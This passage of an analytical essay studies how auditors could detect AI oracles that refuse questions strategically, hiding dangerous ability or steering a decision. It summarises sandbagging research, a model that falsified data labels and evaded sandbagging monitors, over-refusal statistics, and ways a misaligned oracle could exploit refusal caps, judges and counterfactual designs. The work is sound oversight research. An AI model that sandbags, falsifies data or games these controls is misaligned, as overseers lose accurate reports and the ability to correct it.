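The average refusal rate hid clear patterns. Two Russian models refused most often when asked in Russian and about people born in Russia. DeepSeek and Qwen, both Chinese, refused more questions about Chinese figures than about others. Gemini, with its default safety filters on, refused most often about people from the United States and other developed countries.

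Noels and colleagues also looked for omissions within answers. They had no complete list of what a fair description should contain, so they relied on agreement between models. For instance, if at least 80% of the models that gave a valid description linked a person to a particular crime, they counted its absence from another model's description as an omission. Wenxiaoyan, a Chinese model, seldom refused to discuss Chinese figures but often left out points that most other models included, which a count of refusals would have missed.

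The method has weaknesses even with public information. The models agreed on an alleged or opposed crime for only 9 of the 57 figures born in China, so that part of the comparison includes very few people. Most of the models came from Western companies, which could make a non-Western model's ordinary disagreement look like an omission. Some refusals may also have occurred because a model lacked information about the person. Noels and colleagues say it is often impossible to tell whether an omission or refusal was intentional.

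The comparison worked because the answers were public. Every person in the study had a Wikipedia article in all six languages, so the researchers could tell whether a model was refusing or lacked the information. An auditor has no public answer to check when an oracle refuses to predict next year's building costs. He would need several oracles of similar ability, built separately enough that they didn't share the same errors or preferences. If four of five oracles answered the cost question and one refused, the refusal would look suspicious, but the government would already have the figure, so the audit would matter less. If all five refused, they might all have predicted the same bank run, or they might have picked up the same bias from similar training.

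### Opening a random share of refusals under seal

An auditor can use reference questions to learn when the oracle tends to refuse. To check its refusal of a real question, someone has to read the withheld answer. A cleared reviewer can do this for a random sample of refusals, which limits how many dangerous answers anyone sees.

When the oracle refuses, it should first write its answer, its hazard estimate and its reasons into a sealed file. The auditor then records a digital fingerprint of the file, which would change if anyone later altered the contents. After that, he draws lots to decide whether the reviewer opens the file. The draw comes last because an oracle that knew the result in advance could write an honest file only when somebody was going to read it.

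This procedure also makes silence riskier for a misaligned oracle. It could otherwise hide the 9 billion euro forecast without saying anything false, but with a sealed file it must write either the true figure, which a reviewer might find, or a false one, which the final bill could contradict.

If the reviewer opens a share s of the files at random, the chance that k strategic refusals all escape is

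(1 − s)^k

With 5% of files opened, a single strategic refusal escapes with probability 95%. Sixty of them all escape with a probability of about 5%.

| Share opened | One strategic refusal escapes | Ten all escape | Number at which the chance of all escaping falls below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 60% | 59 |
| 10% | 90% | 35% | 29 |
| 20% | 80% | 11% | 14 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.1% | 5 |

These figures hold only if the reviewer recognises every strategic refusal he reads. If he recognises only half of them, sixty strategic refusals would all go undetected about 22% of the time at a 5% sampling rate. He may well do worse, because the file contains the oracle's own argument that answering would be dangerous, and one person can't easily judge whether depositors would have panicked. If two reviewers judged each file separately, their disagreements would at least show how subjective the task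 is. Liu and colleagues' human coders agreed closely on whether a chatbot's reply was a refusal, but that is much easier to judge than whether an answer could have caused a bank to fail.

The reviewer should record which way each withheld answer would have moved the decision, even when he accepts that the answer was dangerous. Refusing to give one harmless answer could be an honest mistake. But if he opens ten files and finds only harmless answers that would have weakened the case for the barrier, honest mistakes are a poor explanation.

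A small random sample is better suited to measuring common errors than to finding rare ones. Pan and Xu had people check 5% of their machine translations and found that all the checked ones were accurate. This was enough to show that bad translations were uncommon, and a few undetected errors would hardly have changed their averages. But a small sample is less suitable for auditing an oracle's refusals, because a few that it missed could change a government's most important decisions.

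The auditor can therefore vary the share of refusals he checks. He might open the sealed answers for 5% of refusals on minor technical points and for half of those that bear on a vote. He can also choose by type of danger, opening the answer about the barrier's cost but leaving the one about sabotage sealed, because the wording of the sabotage question already explains the refusal.

### Reopening old refusals

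Many answers are dangerous only for a limited time. If the oracle refuses because its answer could cause a bank run while the lenders are refinancing in April, the reason for secrecy weakens once they have finished. The auditor can require the oracle to state, when it refuses, what event would make the answer safe to release and when it expects that event to happen, and then open the sealed file on that date. An oracle that said the cost of a barrier would always be dangerous to reveal would need a strong justification.

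Setting the date in advance matters because information tends to stay secret by default. The families in the B-29 case waited more than fifty years to see the accident report.

Some answers become known without anyone opening the file. Once the barrier is complete, the government can compare the final bill with the sealed forecast. If the bill is close to 9 billion euros and the oracle wrote 9 billion, its forecast was good and ministers voted without it. If the oracle wrote 4 billion but had been far more accurate about every other project, the auditor should ask whether it lied in the file.

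Reopened files show the auditor which way each withheld answer pointed, so he can now apply the test for a lean to real refusals as well as to matched pairs. But a government that asks 1,000 questions a year and gets 30 refusals would need more than six years to collect 194 of them, even if every file became safe to open. The files that become safe may not be typical, since a misaligned oracle could prefer to cite dangers that never expire, such as instructions for a weapon.

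Delayed review can't settle whether the answer was dangerous at the time. It is mainly useful as a deterrent, and how well it deters depends on what the oracle wants. An oracle that wants influence over many future decisions has reason to fear losing the government's trust when the file is opened, but one that only wants this barrier won't care what the auditor discovers after it's built.

### One refusal on the decisive question

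All these checks are best at catching an oracle that repeatedly refuses for strategic reasons, but in the estuary case the oracle needs only one such refusal to hide the cost.

Even if all three withheld answers would have counted against the barrier, the pattern could be chance, because an honest oracle's three refusals would all favor the same side a quarter of the time. The auditor would need at least six refusals, all favoring the same side, to pass the usual 5% test. He could ask 299 harmless reference questions and get an answer to every one, because the oracle has no need to refuse them. If a reviewer opens 5% of the files, the cost figure stays sealed 19 times out of 20, and the scheduled reopening comes after the vote.

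More questions wouldn't solve this, because there is no pattern to find. Tests for hidden ability might show that the oracle could have answered, but it doesn't deny that. The auditor can instead list the decisive questions before the oracle has refused any of them, and have a reviewer open every refusal of a listed question before ministers vote. This seems worth the risk of one more reader when the question is about the barrier's cost. It might not be when the question is about the neighbouring country's military response, since a single leak could start the conflict the oracle had warned about.

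## Telling a claimed hazard from hidden ability

Everyone accepts that the oracle can forecast the cost of the estuary barrier, but its ability to answer some other questions is in doubt. Suppose officials want to know whether it can find security flaws in the software that will run the barrier's gates. If it can, they plan to restrict who may use the oracle, because a saboteur could use such flaws to open the gates during a storm. They ask it to name a flaw, and it replies that the answer would be too dangerous to release.

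An oracle that wanted to avoid the restrictions could also sandbag by naming a flaw that doesn't exist, but an expert could check that answer, and a run of strange mistakes might look deliberate. If the oracle instead refuses under the catastrophe clause, the expert has nothing to check. The evaluator records the refusal as caution rather than failure, and still doesn't know whether the oracle can find flaws.

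The officials also lose the chance to repair the flaw. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) separates hiding a dangerous ability from holding back on work that safety depends on, such as a security review, and studies the second by training test models to withhold the vulnerabilities that are hardest to find. An oracle reviewing the gate software could likewise report the easy flaws and call the serious ones too dangerous to describe.

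### What a refusal does to a score

Suppose the officials ask 100 questions of this kind. The oracle refuses 40 and answers 60, 30 of them correctly. If refusals count as failures, it scores 30%. If the officials leave refusals out, it scores 30 out of 60, or 50%. If refusals count as successes, it scores 70%. Under a rule that restricts any system scoring 60% or more, only the last method would lead to restrictions.

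A misaligned oracle can hide its ability better by choosing which questions to refuse. Suppose it can solve 60 of 100 questions. It refuses those 60, tries its best on the other 40, and gets them all wrong.

| Behaviour on 100 questions | Refusals count as failures | Refusals left out | Refusals count as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses 40, gets 30 of the other 60 right | 30% | 50% | 70% |
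| Refuses the 60 it can solve, fails the other 40 | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Refuses all 100 | 0% | No score | 100% |

In the second row, two of the three methods make a capable oracle look as if it has no ability. Its wrong answers are honest attempts, so an expert who read them would find nothing suspicious.

Published benchmarks differ in how they score refusals. In its runs of the hacking benchmark Cybench, *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) counts refused attempts as failures and reports the refusal rate separately. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), which covers biosecurity, leaves refusals out of the pass rate. It also counts a model's own refusals separately from blocks by the provider, which matters because a block by an outside filter isn't evidence of the model's motives. *PentestEval* (2025), a test of security skills, reruns a refused task and doesn't count the refusal as a failure.

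The choice barely affected PentestEval, where models refused 6 of 648 attempts at the tasks that drew any refusals. It can matter a lot in other tests. *JudgeSense* (2026), which tests language models as judges of other systems' output, found that one model declined a quarter of the items about relevance while another declined none of them. *JudgeSense* also reports worst-case bounds, because the missing verdicts are not a random sample and accuracy on the answered items can therefore mislead.

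For a test of ability, those bounds are easy to calculate. If an oracle gets C of N questions right and refuses R, then

C/N ≤ share it could get right ≤ (C + R)/N

The lower bound counts refusals as failures and the upper bound counts them as successes. The gap between them is the refusal rate, R/N, so each refusal makes the test less informative. The upper bound also assumes that the oracle tried on the questions it answered. If it got some wrong on purpose, its ability could be above the upper bound.

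Which method is safe depends on what the officials will do with the score:

| Decision | Safer treatment of refusals |
|---|---|
| Whether the oracle is too capable to release without restrictions | Count them as successes, since it might have been able to answer |
| Whether officials can depend on it to do a job | Count them as failures, since officials get no answer |
| How far to trust the answers it does give | Leave them out, but report the refusal rate beside the score |
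| Whether it turns away dangerous requests | Count them as successes, but also test harmless requests |

A test of refusals must include harmless requests, because otherwise a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score. In an example from *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, refused 99% of harmful requests disguised by an encoding. It may have recognised the harm through the disguise or simply refused anything encoded, and only testing it on encoded harmless requests could show which. Even a high refusal rate on dangerous requests doesn't make a system safe, because, as *FUSE* (2026) points out, the model may still give usable help on the few it answers.

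Developers can avoid some of these problems by testing a version of the model without its usual refusals. Anthropic used a "helpful-only" version of Claude Opus 5 to measure its ability to run a harmful influence campaign, while the fully trained model continued to refuse. Testing only with safeguards on can hide an improvement. The system card for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that the model was somewhat more capable than its predecessor on most cyber evaluations without safeguards, but comparable to it with safeguards on.

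### Four reasons for the same refusal

The oracle's refusal to name a flaw in the gate software could have any of four causes:

- **Real hazard.** It has found a flaw that a saboteur could use.
- **Lack of ability.** It can't find a flaw, and it refuses because training has taught it to refuse questions that sound like this one.
- **Mistaken caution.** It has found a harmless bug and overestimates the danger of describing it.
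- **Deliberate hiding.** It doesn't want officials to learn that it can find flaws. This is a strategic refusal in which the hidden fact is the oracle's own skill.

Deliberate hiding can coincide with a real hazard, as any strategic refusal can. Otherwise, different observations are useful for different pairs.

| Possible causes | Observation that would help separate them |
|---|---|
| Real hazard or lack of ability | A cleared expert opens the sealed answer and checks whether it names a genuine flaw |
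| Real hazard or mistaken caution | The expert tries the flaw on an isolated copy of the gates and sees whether it does any damage |
| Real hazard or deliberate hiding | Officials change what the oracle would lose by showing the skill. Concern about the danger alone shouldn't vary with this |
| Lack of ability or mistaken caution | Officials ask for equally subtle faults in a harmless program, such as a calendar. An overcautious oracle can find them and an incapable one can't |
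| Lack of ability or deliberate hiding | Officials train a copy of the oracle on a correct example. Hidden skill should return quickly, while missing skill should improve slowly |
| Mistaken caution or deliberate hiding | Officials make the wording less alarming, then separately change what the oracle would lose. Caution should respond to the wording and hiding to the loss |

The sealed answer is less useful against an oracle that deliberately hides its ability, because the oracle could put a worthless answer in the file. That answer would look to the expert like a lack of ability or a mistake.

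The most direct test of motive is to change what the oracle would lose. In an experiment that *Propensities Please* (2026) describes, researchers give a model ordinary data-analysis questions but tell it that the test is a proxy for a dangerous ability, falsifying research results. They also tell it that it has answered ten questions correctly so far, and that models with more than ten correct answers will go through training to remove the ability. A model that then does worse on an easy question has shown that it may sandbag to protect itself. The paper acknowledges that this establishes a tendency and doesn't prove sandbagging on any other test.

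Officials could adapt this for refusals by asking the oracle 200 harmless programming questions and telling it, for half of them, that a right answer will lead to restrictions. If it refuses 5 of the 100 ordinary questions and 30 of the 100 with the warning, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But the warning might also have convinced an honest oracle that the questions were dangerous. To rule that out, officials should tell the oracle for all 200 questions that they consider the skill dangerous, and vary only whether they say a right answer will lead to restrictions. The test also requires the oracle to believe what they tell it.

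### How often honest systems refuse by mistake

An odd refusal is strong evidence of hiding only if honest systems rarely make odd refusals. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that officials initially see a 10% chance that the oracle is misaligned. Suppose also that a misaligned oracle would refuse every harmless question that an honest one would refuse by mistake, and would strategically refuse half of the other harmless questions.

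| Honest oracle refuses harmless questions | Suspicion after one such refusal |
|---|---|
| 1% of the time | 85% |
| 10% of the time | 38% |
| 60% of the time | 13% |

Real models cover this whole range. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 30 model variants on whether they recognize when the documents they are given can't support an answer. The researchers took answerable questions and introduced mild, moderate or severe defects into the question or the documents, such as a contradiction, a missing fact or a false premise. A model should still answer when the defect is mild, and otherwise refuse and give the right reason.

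No frontier model that Muhamed and colleagues tested scored above 80% on both of their main measures, which cover when and how to respond. Claude-4-Sonnet had the best refusal accuracy on questions with short answers, at 73.0%. On harder questions that drew on several documents, it fell to 36.1%, and DeepSeek-R1 had the best score, at 47.4%. On the short-answer set, GPT-4o missed only 4.3% of the refusals it should have made, but it wrongly refused more than 60% of the answerable questions. It also identified the right reason for refusing only 54.1% of the time. Results didn't improve with larger models or longer reasoning.

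GPT-4o turned down six answerable questions in ten, often giving the wrong reason. Ordinary error explains this much more simply than a deliberate plan does, though an auditor might have suspected one. But the results are for 2025 models, and the test concerns flawed documents, not dangerous answers. Human reviewers also judged 6.9% of a sample of the short-answer items and 11.7% of the harder ones to be faulty, so some of the apparent errors may come from faults in the benchmark.

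Tests with risky subject matter found far fewer refusals. The six refusals in PentestEval were 0.93% of the attempts at tasks that involved writing or revising attacks, and the models refused none of the other tasks. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) asked models about military law and rules of engagement. Qwen 3 Next 80B refused most often, declining nine questions, or 1.7%. The refusals tended to be on questions with serious consequences, such as when soldiers may open fire or how to treat detainees. A strategic oracle would also concentrate its refusals on important questions, so the officials can't treat that pattern alone as a sign of strategy.

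OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 to refuse harmless requests. But officials can't use an error rate from a different system or subject, so they have to measure their own oracle's rate with a reference set before they interpret a refusal.

### An auditing game with hidden sandbaggers

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic tested whether auditors could find hidden ability under realistic conditions. A red team of three or four people prepared five language models, and a blue team of about the same size had to decide which were sandbagging and on which tasks.

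The red team trained two of the five models, Cedar and Oak, to perform below their ability in tests. It kept a way to restore their performance, so it could prove that the ability was there. The other three, Baobab, Maple and Yew, were benign. To provoke false alarms, the red team gave Baobab a habit of using double negatives and made Maple switch languages while reasoning. Oak also used double negatives, so strange behaviour didn't show that a model was benign.

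The tasks were reasoning puzzles, programming, difficult science questions, hacking challenges and tic-tac-toe against a perfect opponent. Cedar underperformed on many of them, while Oak underperformed only on the hacking challenges. The blue team could compare each model with a weaker model that the team knew was benign. In the first phase, the team had 160 person-hours to read outputs, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models.

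| Model | Truth | Blue team's confidence in sandbagging, phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on hacking only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one model correctly in phase one and two in phase two. After phase one, it was confident that Cedar was the only model anyone should deploy. Its correct verdict on Oak was partly luck, because the team was more suspicious of Oak's performance on reasoning puzzles, where Oak wasn't sandbagging, than of its performance on hacking. Taylor and colleagues think the blue team probably exaggerated its confidence, since the rules required at least 90% confidence on each sandbagger to win.

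**Reading outputs** failed against Cedar because its mistakes looked like those of a genuinely weaker model. It also produced false alarms. An automated reader found Baobab's 49.9% score on the science questions suspiciously close to 50%. The blue team found Yew's behaviour suspicious, although Yew was a copy of the benign comparison model with extra layers that did nothing. In an easier practice game, the blue team had caught a sandbagger that sometimes made obviously intentional errors, and had accused no benign models.

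Changing the prompt didn't separate the groups either. Some benign models improved more than Cedar did, sometimes after prompts unrelated to the task.

**Internal probes** did better. These are simple classifiers that look for patterns in a model's internal activity, in this case a pattern associated with dishonesty. The probes gave Cedar raised scores on many tasks, but they also reacted to Baobab's double negatives and didn't work on Oak. The blue team didn't know how much to trust the probes and largely ignored them.

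**Further training on the same task** was the most effective method. The blue team trained each model on a single correct solution and looked for a jump in its score on the rest of the task. Cedar improved sharply, which is how they caught it. They ran out of time to test Oak's hacking this way, but later analysis showed that the training would have raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points. Oak had been hiding only about 13 points, so the size of a jump doesn't measure how much a model was holding back. Benign models' scores sometimes jumped too. Baobab, for example, gained 10 points on the science questions, and the blue team continued to suspect it.

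**Training on a different task** brought back Cedar's ability because Cedar sandbagged broadly. Training it on a science example raised its hacking score by 17 points. Training on a different task had no effect on Oak, so the blue team cleared Oak in phase two.

Anti-refusal training, which teaches a model to comply with harmful requests, nearly eliminated refusals but recovered no hidden ability, and scores on most tasks fell. Earlier studies had more success, though they often trained on material much closer to the test. Removing an oracle's refusals may therefore only replace them with poor answers.

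After the game, the researchers added noise to the models' weights, which can disrupt whatever causes the underperformance. Scores rose by an average of 9% on tasks where a model was sandbagging and 4% where it wasn't, but the results varied too much to be reliable. The researchers also used a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into interpretable features, and found some suspicious features in the sandbagging models. But in the original, untampered model, the most active feature during tests concerned refusing unethical requests, although the model hadn't refused anything.

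Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train models on the test's own tasks to remove possible sandbagging, without first proving that it is there. Removing it is easier than detecting it because developers don't have to distinguish a sandbagger from a benign model that needed practice. They also want more work on detection, since developers still need to know whether a model is scheming.

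The evidence for this method is limited because the game had one blue team and both sandbaggers came from the same base model. A model that sandbags because of its own goals may also be harder to restore than one trained to sandbag for an experiment. It might perform well during training to avoid being changed, then hold back elsewhere.

Cedar and Oak hid their ability by giving bad answers, not by claiming a hazard, so an auditor of refusals faces further problems. To use the recommended method on the gate software, he needs a correct example to train the oracle on, and that example may describe a dangerous flaw. He could train an isolated copy on flaws in retired software, but Oak's case suggests that the effect of this training might not carry over to the gate software if the oracle hides only one skill. And nobody can write an example for questions that only the oracle can answer.

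### What later tests and system cards add

Asking a model whether it sandbags is easy, but models that don't sandbag can say that they do. *Did you lie?* (2026) put 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging to several models, including Cedar and Oak. Llama-3.3-70B, the ordinary model from which the red team built both, falsely reported sandbagging on three of the questions. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B did so on six. Three other ordinary models never did, so an auditor has to learn how a particular model answers before treating a "yes" as evidence.

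Another 2026 paper, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, looks for models that favour certain positions in a multiple-choice list when told to underperform. It warns against using this signal alone. The method can't detect an oracle that refuses, because it requires the model to choose an answer. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) tries to explain the internal mechanism. Auditors could use that explanation to bring out hidden ability, but the paper acknowledges that others could use it to train sandbagging that resists auditors.

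Developers have started to check their own dangerous-capability tests. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic had another model grade 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts for refusals, deliberate inaccuracy and low helpfulness, according to a passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. This should catch open refusals and clumsy errors. But a model like Cedar might well pass, since Cedar's outputs contained nothing suspicious for the blue team to find.

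According to OpenAI's system card for Astra, when testers told the model to sandbag, it did so without being detected, even by monitors built to look for sandbagging. The company adds that a monitor that sees only a model's actions would struggle to tell deliberate underperformance from a real lack of ability. OpenAI's shorter safety overview says these findings come largely from tests that instruct the model to evade monitoring. They therefore show that Astra can sandbag but don't establish that it chooses to.

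### Whether a deployed model has done this

As of October 2026, there appears to be no public demonstration of a deployed model claiming a hazard to hide its ability or steer a decision. Chatbots' uneven refusals on political topics don't demonstrate this, since developers' rules or training data could explain them.

The UK AI Security Institute tested for behavior close to strategic refusal in simulated work at an AI company. It found very few cases of Astra refusing to help with AI safety research and none of Astra sabotaging that research unprompted. This is modest evidence that Astra doesn't refuse strategically in this kind of work.

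A test by Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI systems, came closer to showing a model acting on a preference. In a simulated study of AI welfare, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. In some follow-up conversations, Astra repeated the false claims to a human or withheld a correction. When the instructions explained that inaccurate data would harm the welfare of AI systems, it falsified no labels in 20,000 runs. These models altered data and didn't claim any hazard, but the result makes it harder to assume that a deployed model would never withhold information to influence an outcome.

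Low rates of misconduct in such tests are also hard to interpret. In 41.1% of Apollo's samples at one reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest, Astra's written reasoning included statements that it was being evaluated. Apollo, which had only three days for its tests, concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's being aligned.

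## Limiting what a refusal can achieve

Officials who can't tell whether an oracle is misaligned can still reduce what it gains by refusing. But most methods let some dangerous answers out, and an oracle that knows the rules can exploit several of these methods.

### Rationing refusals

The government could let the oracle refuse at most 3% of questions. In the worked example, where 1% of answers are truly hazardous, a misaligned oracle facing wary officials hides about 9% of harmless answers. With the cap, an oracle that refuses to give every hazardous answer can hide only about 2% of harmless ones, although two thirds of its refusals are still strategic.

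The cap is most useful where officials tend to take refusals at face value. Over 100 projects, trusting officials, who value every refused project at 0.5, overestimate the strategically withheld ones by a total of about 12 without the cap and about 1 with it. For wary officials, the total falls only from 0.41 to 0.33. They know that the cap makes a larger share of refusals honest, so they raise their estimate of a refused project from 0.09 to 0.17, and the oracle gains more from each strategic refusal.

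The oracle can also run out of refusals. Suppose it gets three per 100 questions and must answer the rest. Even an honest oracle would have more than three hazardous answers about 2% of the time. A misaligned oracle that wanted to release a dangerous answer could use all three refusals on harmless questions at the start. There would then be a 62% chance that at least one of the other 97 answers is hazardous, and the government would receive it.

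Officials could avoid automatic release by sending any refusal beyond the cap to a human reviewer. They could also ask all 100 questions at once, so an honest oracle could save its refusals for the worst hazards. But a misaligned oracle could then compare all 166,751 possible records before choosing one, and officials couldn't base later questions on earlier answers.

Another control is to reset the oracle after each question, which *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (Sarma and Hay, 2017) lists as a way to prevent long-term manipulation. An oracle with no memory of earlier questions would find it harder to spread decoy refusals across a session. It could still recognise the cost question as important and refuse to answer it. For questions that officials have listed as decisive, only a cap of zero refusals prevents this, and officials then get the cost figure even if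 it really would start a bank run.

### A judge that makes its own forecasts

The government could give the final decision on each refusal to a judge, either a separately trained system or a human panel. The judge reads the answer that the oracle proposes to withhold, then upholds the refusal or releases the answer. If the judge reviews only refusals, it can't hide anything that the oracle discloses.

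Suppose, with made-up error rates, that the judge upholds 90% of refusals of hazardous answers and 10% of refusals of harmless ones. In the worked example, a misaligned oracle would then try to withhold every value below about 0.22, because it loses nothing when a refusal is overruled. The judge would uphold a tenth of its refusals of harmless answers, so it would hide about 2% of harmless answers, much as it would under the 3% cap. One in ten hazardous answers would be released. The oracle would also attempt about 23 refusals per 100 questions, compared with one for an honest oracle, so it would have to attempt fewer if it wanted to keep officials' trust.

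These gains disappear if the judge relies on the oracle's forecasts. A judge that accepts the oracle's hazard estimates will uphold refusals to give harmless answers nearly as often as refusals to give hazardous ones. This reliance can be indirect, as when developers trained the judge on the oracle's past estimates, or a panel of economists reads the oracle's argument before forming a view. To prevent this, officials should give the judge the question and the answer but not the oracle's estimate or reasons.

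The judge will then miss dangers that only the oracle can foresee. To catch some of them, officials could let the oracle pass on facts that the judge can verify, such as which banks hold the project's debt, and leave the forecast to the judge. But a misaligned oracle could choose true facts that make a harmless answer look dangerous.

A judge could also defer a decision instead of releasing or withholding the answer. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, suggests allowing for this by giving a guardrail a range of probabilities of harm. For instance, it could release answers whose whole range is below the threshold, withhold those whose whole range is above it, and send the rest to a panel. If an oracle raised only the top of an answer's range above the threshold, the answer would then go to the panel instead of being withheld. However, more people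 would read answers that may be dangerous.

### Comparing several oracles

If the government consults three oracles, it can compare which questions each one refuses, but it needs a rule for when they disagree. Suppose each oracle has a 10% chance of being misaligned in favour of the barrier, each would miss 5% of real hazards, and these failures are independent.

| Rule | Chance that strategic refusal hides the cost | Chance that a hazardous answer gets out |
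|---|---|---|
| One oracle decides | 10% | 5% |
| Release if any of three answers | 0.1% | 14% |
| Release if at least two answer | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| Release only if all three answer | 27% | 0.01% |

With these numbers, majority rule is better than a single oracle on both counts, but the improvement depends on the oracles being independent. If the three oracles share most of their training, and each further oracle has a 90% chance of being misaligned when the others are, all three will be misaligned about 8% of the time. Releasing an answer when any of them gives it would then prevent few strategic refusals. If the three are copies of one model, their agreement provides no extra evidence.

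An auditor can measure part of this problem with harmless reference questions. If two oracles each wrongly refuse 50 out of 1,000 and their errors are independent, they should both refuse only two or three of the same questions. If they both refuse 40 of the same questions, a second refusal adds little to the first. Two oracles could pass this test and still share a preference that affects only important votes, so officials should also ask whether the developers used the same base model, the same data or each other's outputs. Disagreement between closely related oracles can still be informative, because if one refuses the cost question and the other answers it, the refusal needs explaining.

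*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes zero-sum competition between predictors to avoid performative prediction, in which a forecast changes the outcome it describes. If one oracle's gain is always another's loss, they can't increase their combined reward by staying silent together. Competition for reward would do less to stop two oracles that both wanted the barrier built. Bengio and colleagues' safety guarantee covers a single predictor, and they leave open whether it holds when several interact.

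### Rewarding only the answers that nobody reads

A different approach is to give the oracle no reason to care how people respond to its answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, describe a "counterfactual oracle" that works as follows:

1. Officials ask about something they will later be able to measure, F, such as the final cost of the barrier.
2. The oracle writes its answer, o, without knowing whether anyone will read it.
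3. With a small probability, a random device triggers an erasure, E, which hides the answer from everyone.
4. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then do officials read the answer.
5. If there is an erasure, an automated system waits for the true value of F and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

The reward is

I_E × S(F, o)

where I_E is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. S is a proper scoring rule, meaning that the oracle gets the highest expected score by reporting its honest expectation. One example is −(F − o)². Since the oracle can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer, its best answer is the expected value of F in that case.

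This works well for the cost question. If the ministers never see the oracle's answer, they will use the engineers' figure and build the barrier, so the oracle's best answer is 9 billion euros, which is what the barrier would then cost. Ministers who see that answer can cancel the project.

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) shows why this works by drawing arrows from causes to effects. In an ordinary question-answering system, one arrow runs from the answer to the state of the world, because people act on what they read. Another runs from the state of the world to the reward, because events determine whether the answer was correct. A system can have an incentive to influence something only if a chain of arrows leads from that thing to the reward. The counterfactual design always removes one of the two arrows.

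| Case | Answer affects the world | World affects the reward | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary oracle | Yes | Yes | Motive and means to steer |
| Officials read the answer | Yes | No | Means but no motive |
| Erasure hides the answer | No | Yes | Motive but no means |

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) draws the same design as two parallel worlds. The reward depends only on the world where nobody reads the answer. In a variant from *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), erasures happen only in the imagined world that the system uses for planning.

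### Letting a counterfactual oracle refuse

If "refuse" is a permitted output, designers have to decide how to score it. With squared error, the expected score of the best answer is minus the variance of F, which measures the oracle's uncertainty. If costs are in billions of euros and a refusal scores −4, the oracle will refuse whenever the variance of F is above 4, which means a standard deviation above 2 billion euros.

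The oracle would therefore refuse only because it was uncertain, never because the answer was dangerous. Its reward doesn't depend on any harm that follows when people read an answer, so it would tell officials where to place an explosive charge if it could predict the damage accurately. The design removes the motive for justified refusals as well as strategic ones.

A guardrail or a separate judge would have to withhold the answer, and it would need a forecast of what happens when people read it. The counterfactual oracle isn't trained to make that forecast, because it is rewarded only when nobody reads its answer. Officials could train a second oracle to forecast the effects of releasing the first one's answers, but they would have to release some dangerous answers to score its forecasts about them.

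The design also assumes that the oracle cares only about its reward. If training has accidentally given it a preference for the barrier, the reward may be too weak to outweigh that preference. For example, if 1% of answers get erased and a refusal scores 4 points less than an answer would, refusing lowers the oracle's reward by 0.04 points on average, which even a slight preference for the barrier could outweigh. Designers could increase this penalty by erasing more answers, but ministers would then have to vote without an answer more often.

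### Objections to counterfactual oracles

The oracle learns slowly because it learns only from erased answers. At a 1% erasure rate, it needs about 100,000 questions to get 1,000 scores, and officials may wait years to learn what a barrier cost. In the discussion of *problems with counterfactual oracles*, commenters suggest training the system beforehand and using erasures mainly to keep it up to date. One worries that the system could learn the wrong lesson from the zero rewards for unerased answers, and another replies that developers could skip learning in those cases.

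Commenters in the same discussion doubt that anyone could build an automated scorer that a superintelligent system couldn't manipulate. The design protects people from manipulation by hiding the answer from them during scoring, but then nobody checks what the oracle does to the scorer.

The answers can also become wrong once people read them. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people read a forecast, the company earned 70% of the profit it would otherwise have made plus 60% of the forecast, so a company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 after a forecast of 6. The network's error fell to zero on erased forecasts but not on published ones.

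Heitzig argues that this is a basic flaw. Once an official reads the answer, the assumption that nobody reads it is false. If the outcome depends on what she believes, the answer describes what would have happened if nobody had read it. This matters little when forecasting the cost of the barrier, but a lot when forecasting the neighbouring country's response, which may depend on what the government does with the forecast.

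Heitzig proposes instead that the oracle report a set of probabilities that stays correct after publication. A fixed rule chooses the set, so the oracle cannot choose among self-fulfilling forecasts. In simple cases, the set is a range between the probability of the event after a refusal and the self-fulfilling forecast that people would reach if they started from that probability and kept asking for an updated one. Heitzig proves that the set is never empty, so the rule itself never produces a refusal. A guardrail could still withhold the result, and a predictor that misreported what would happen after a refusal could shift the range.

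Rubi and Johannes raise a further problem. An oracle that assumes it doesn't exist may predict that people will build a second oracle and ask that one instead. The second would likewise predict a third, and so on, until the first oracle's answer depends on a chain of hypothetical answers. One reply is to have the first oracle assume that nobody reads any oracle's answer.

A real second oracle causes a similar problem. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn officials not to ask another oracle a question whose answer was erased, because the first oracle would then predict a world in which the officials had read the second oracle's answer. This warning conflicts with comparing several oracles, unless a single random draw erases all their answers together.

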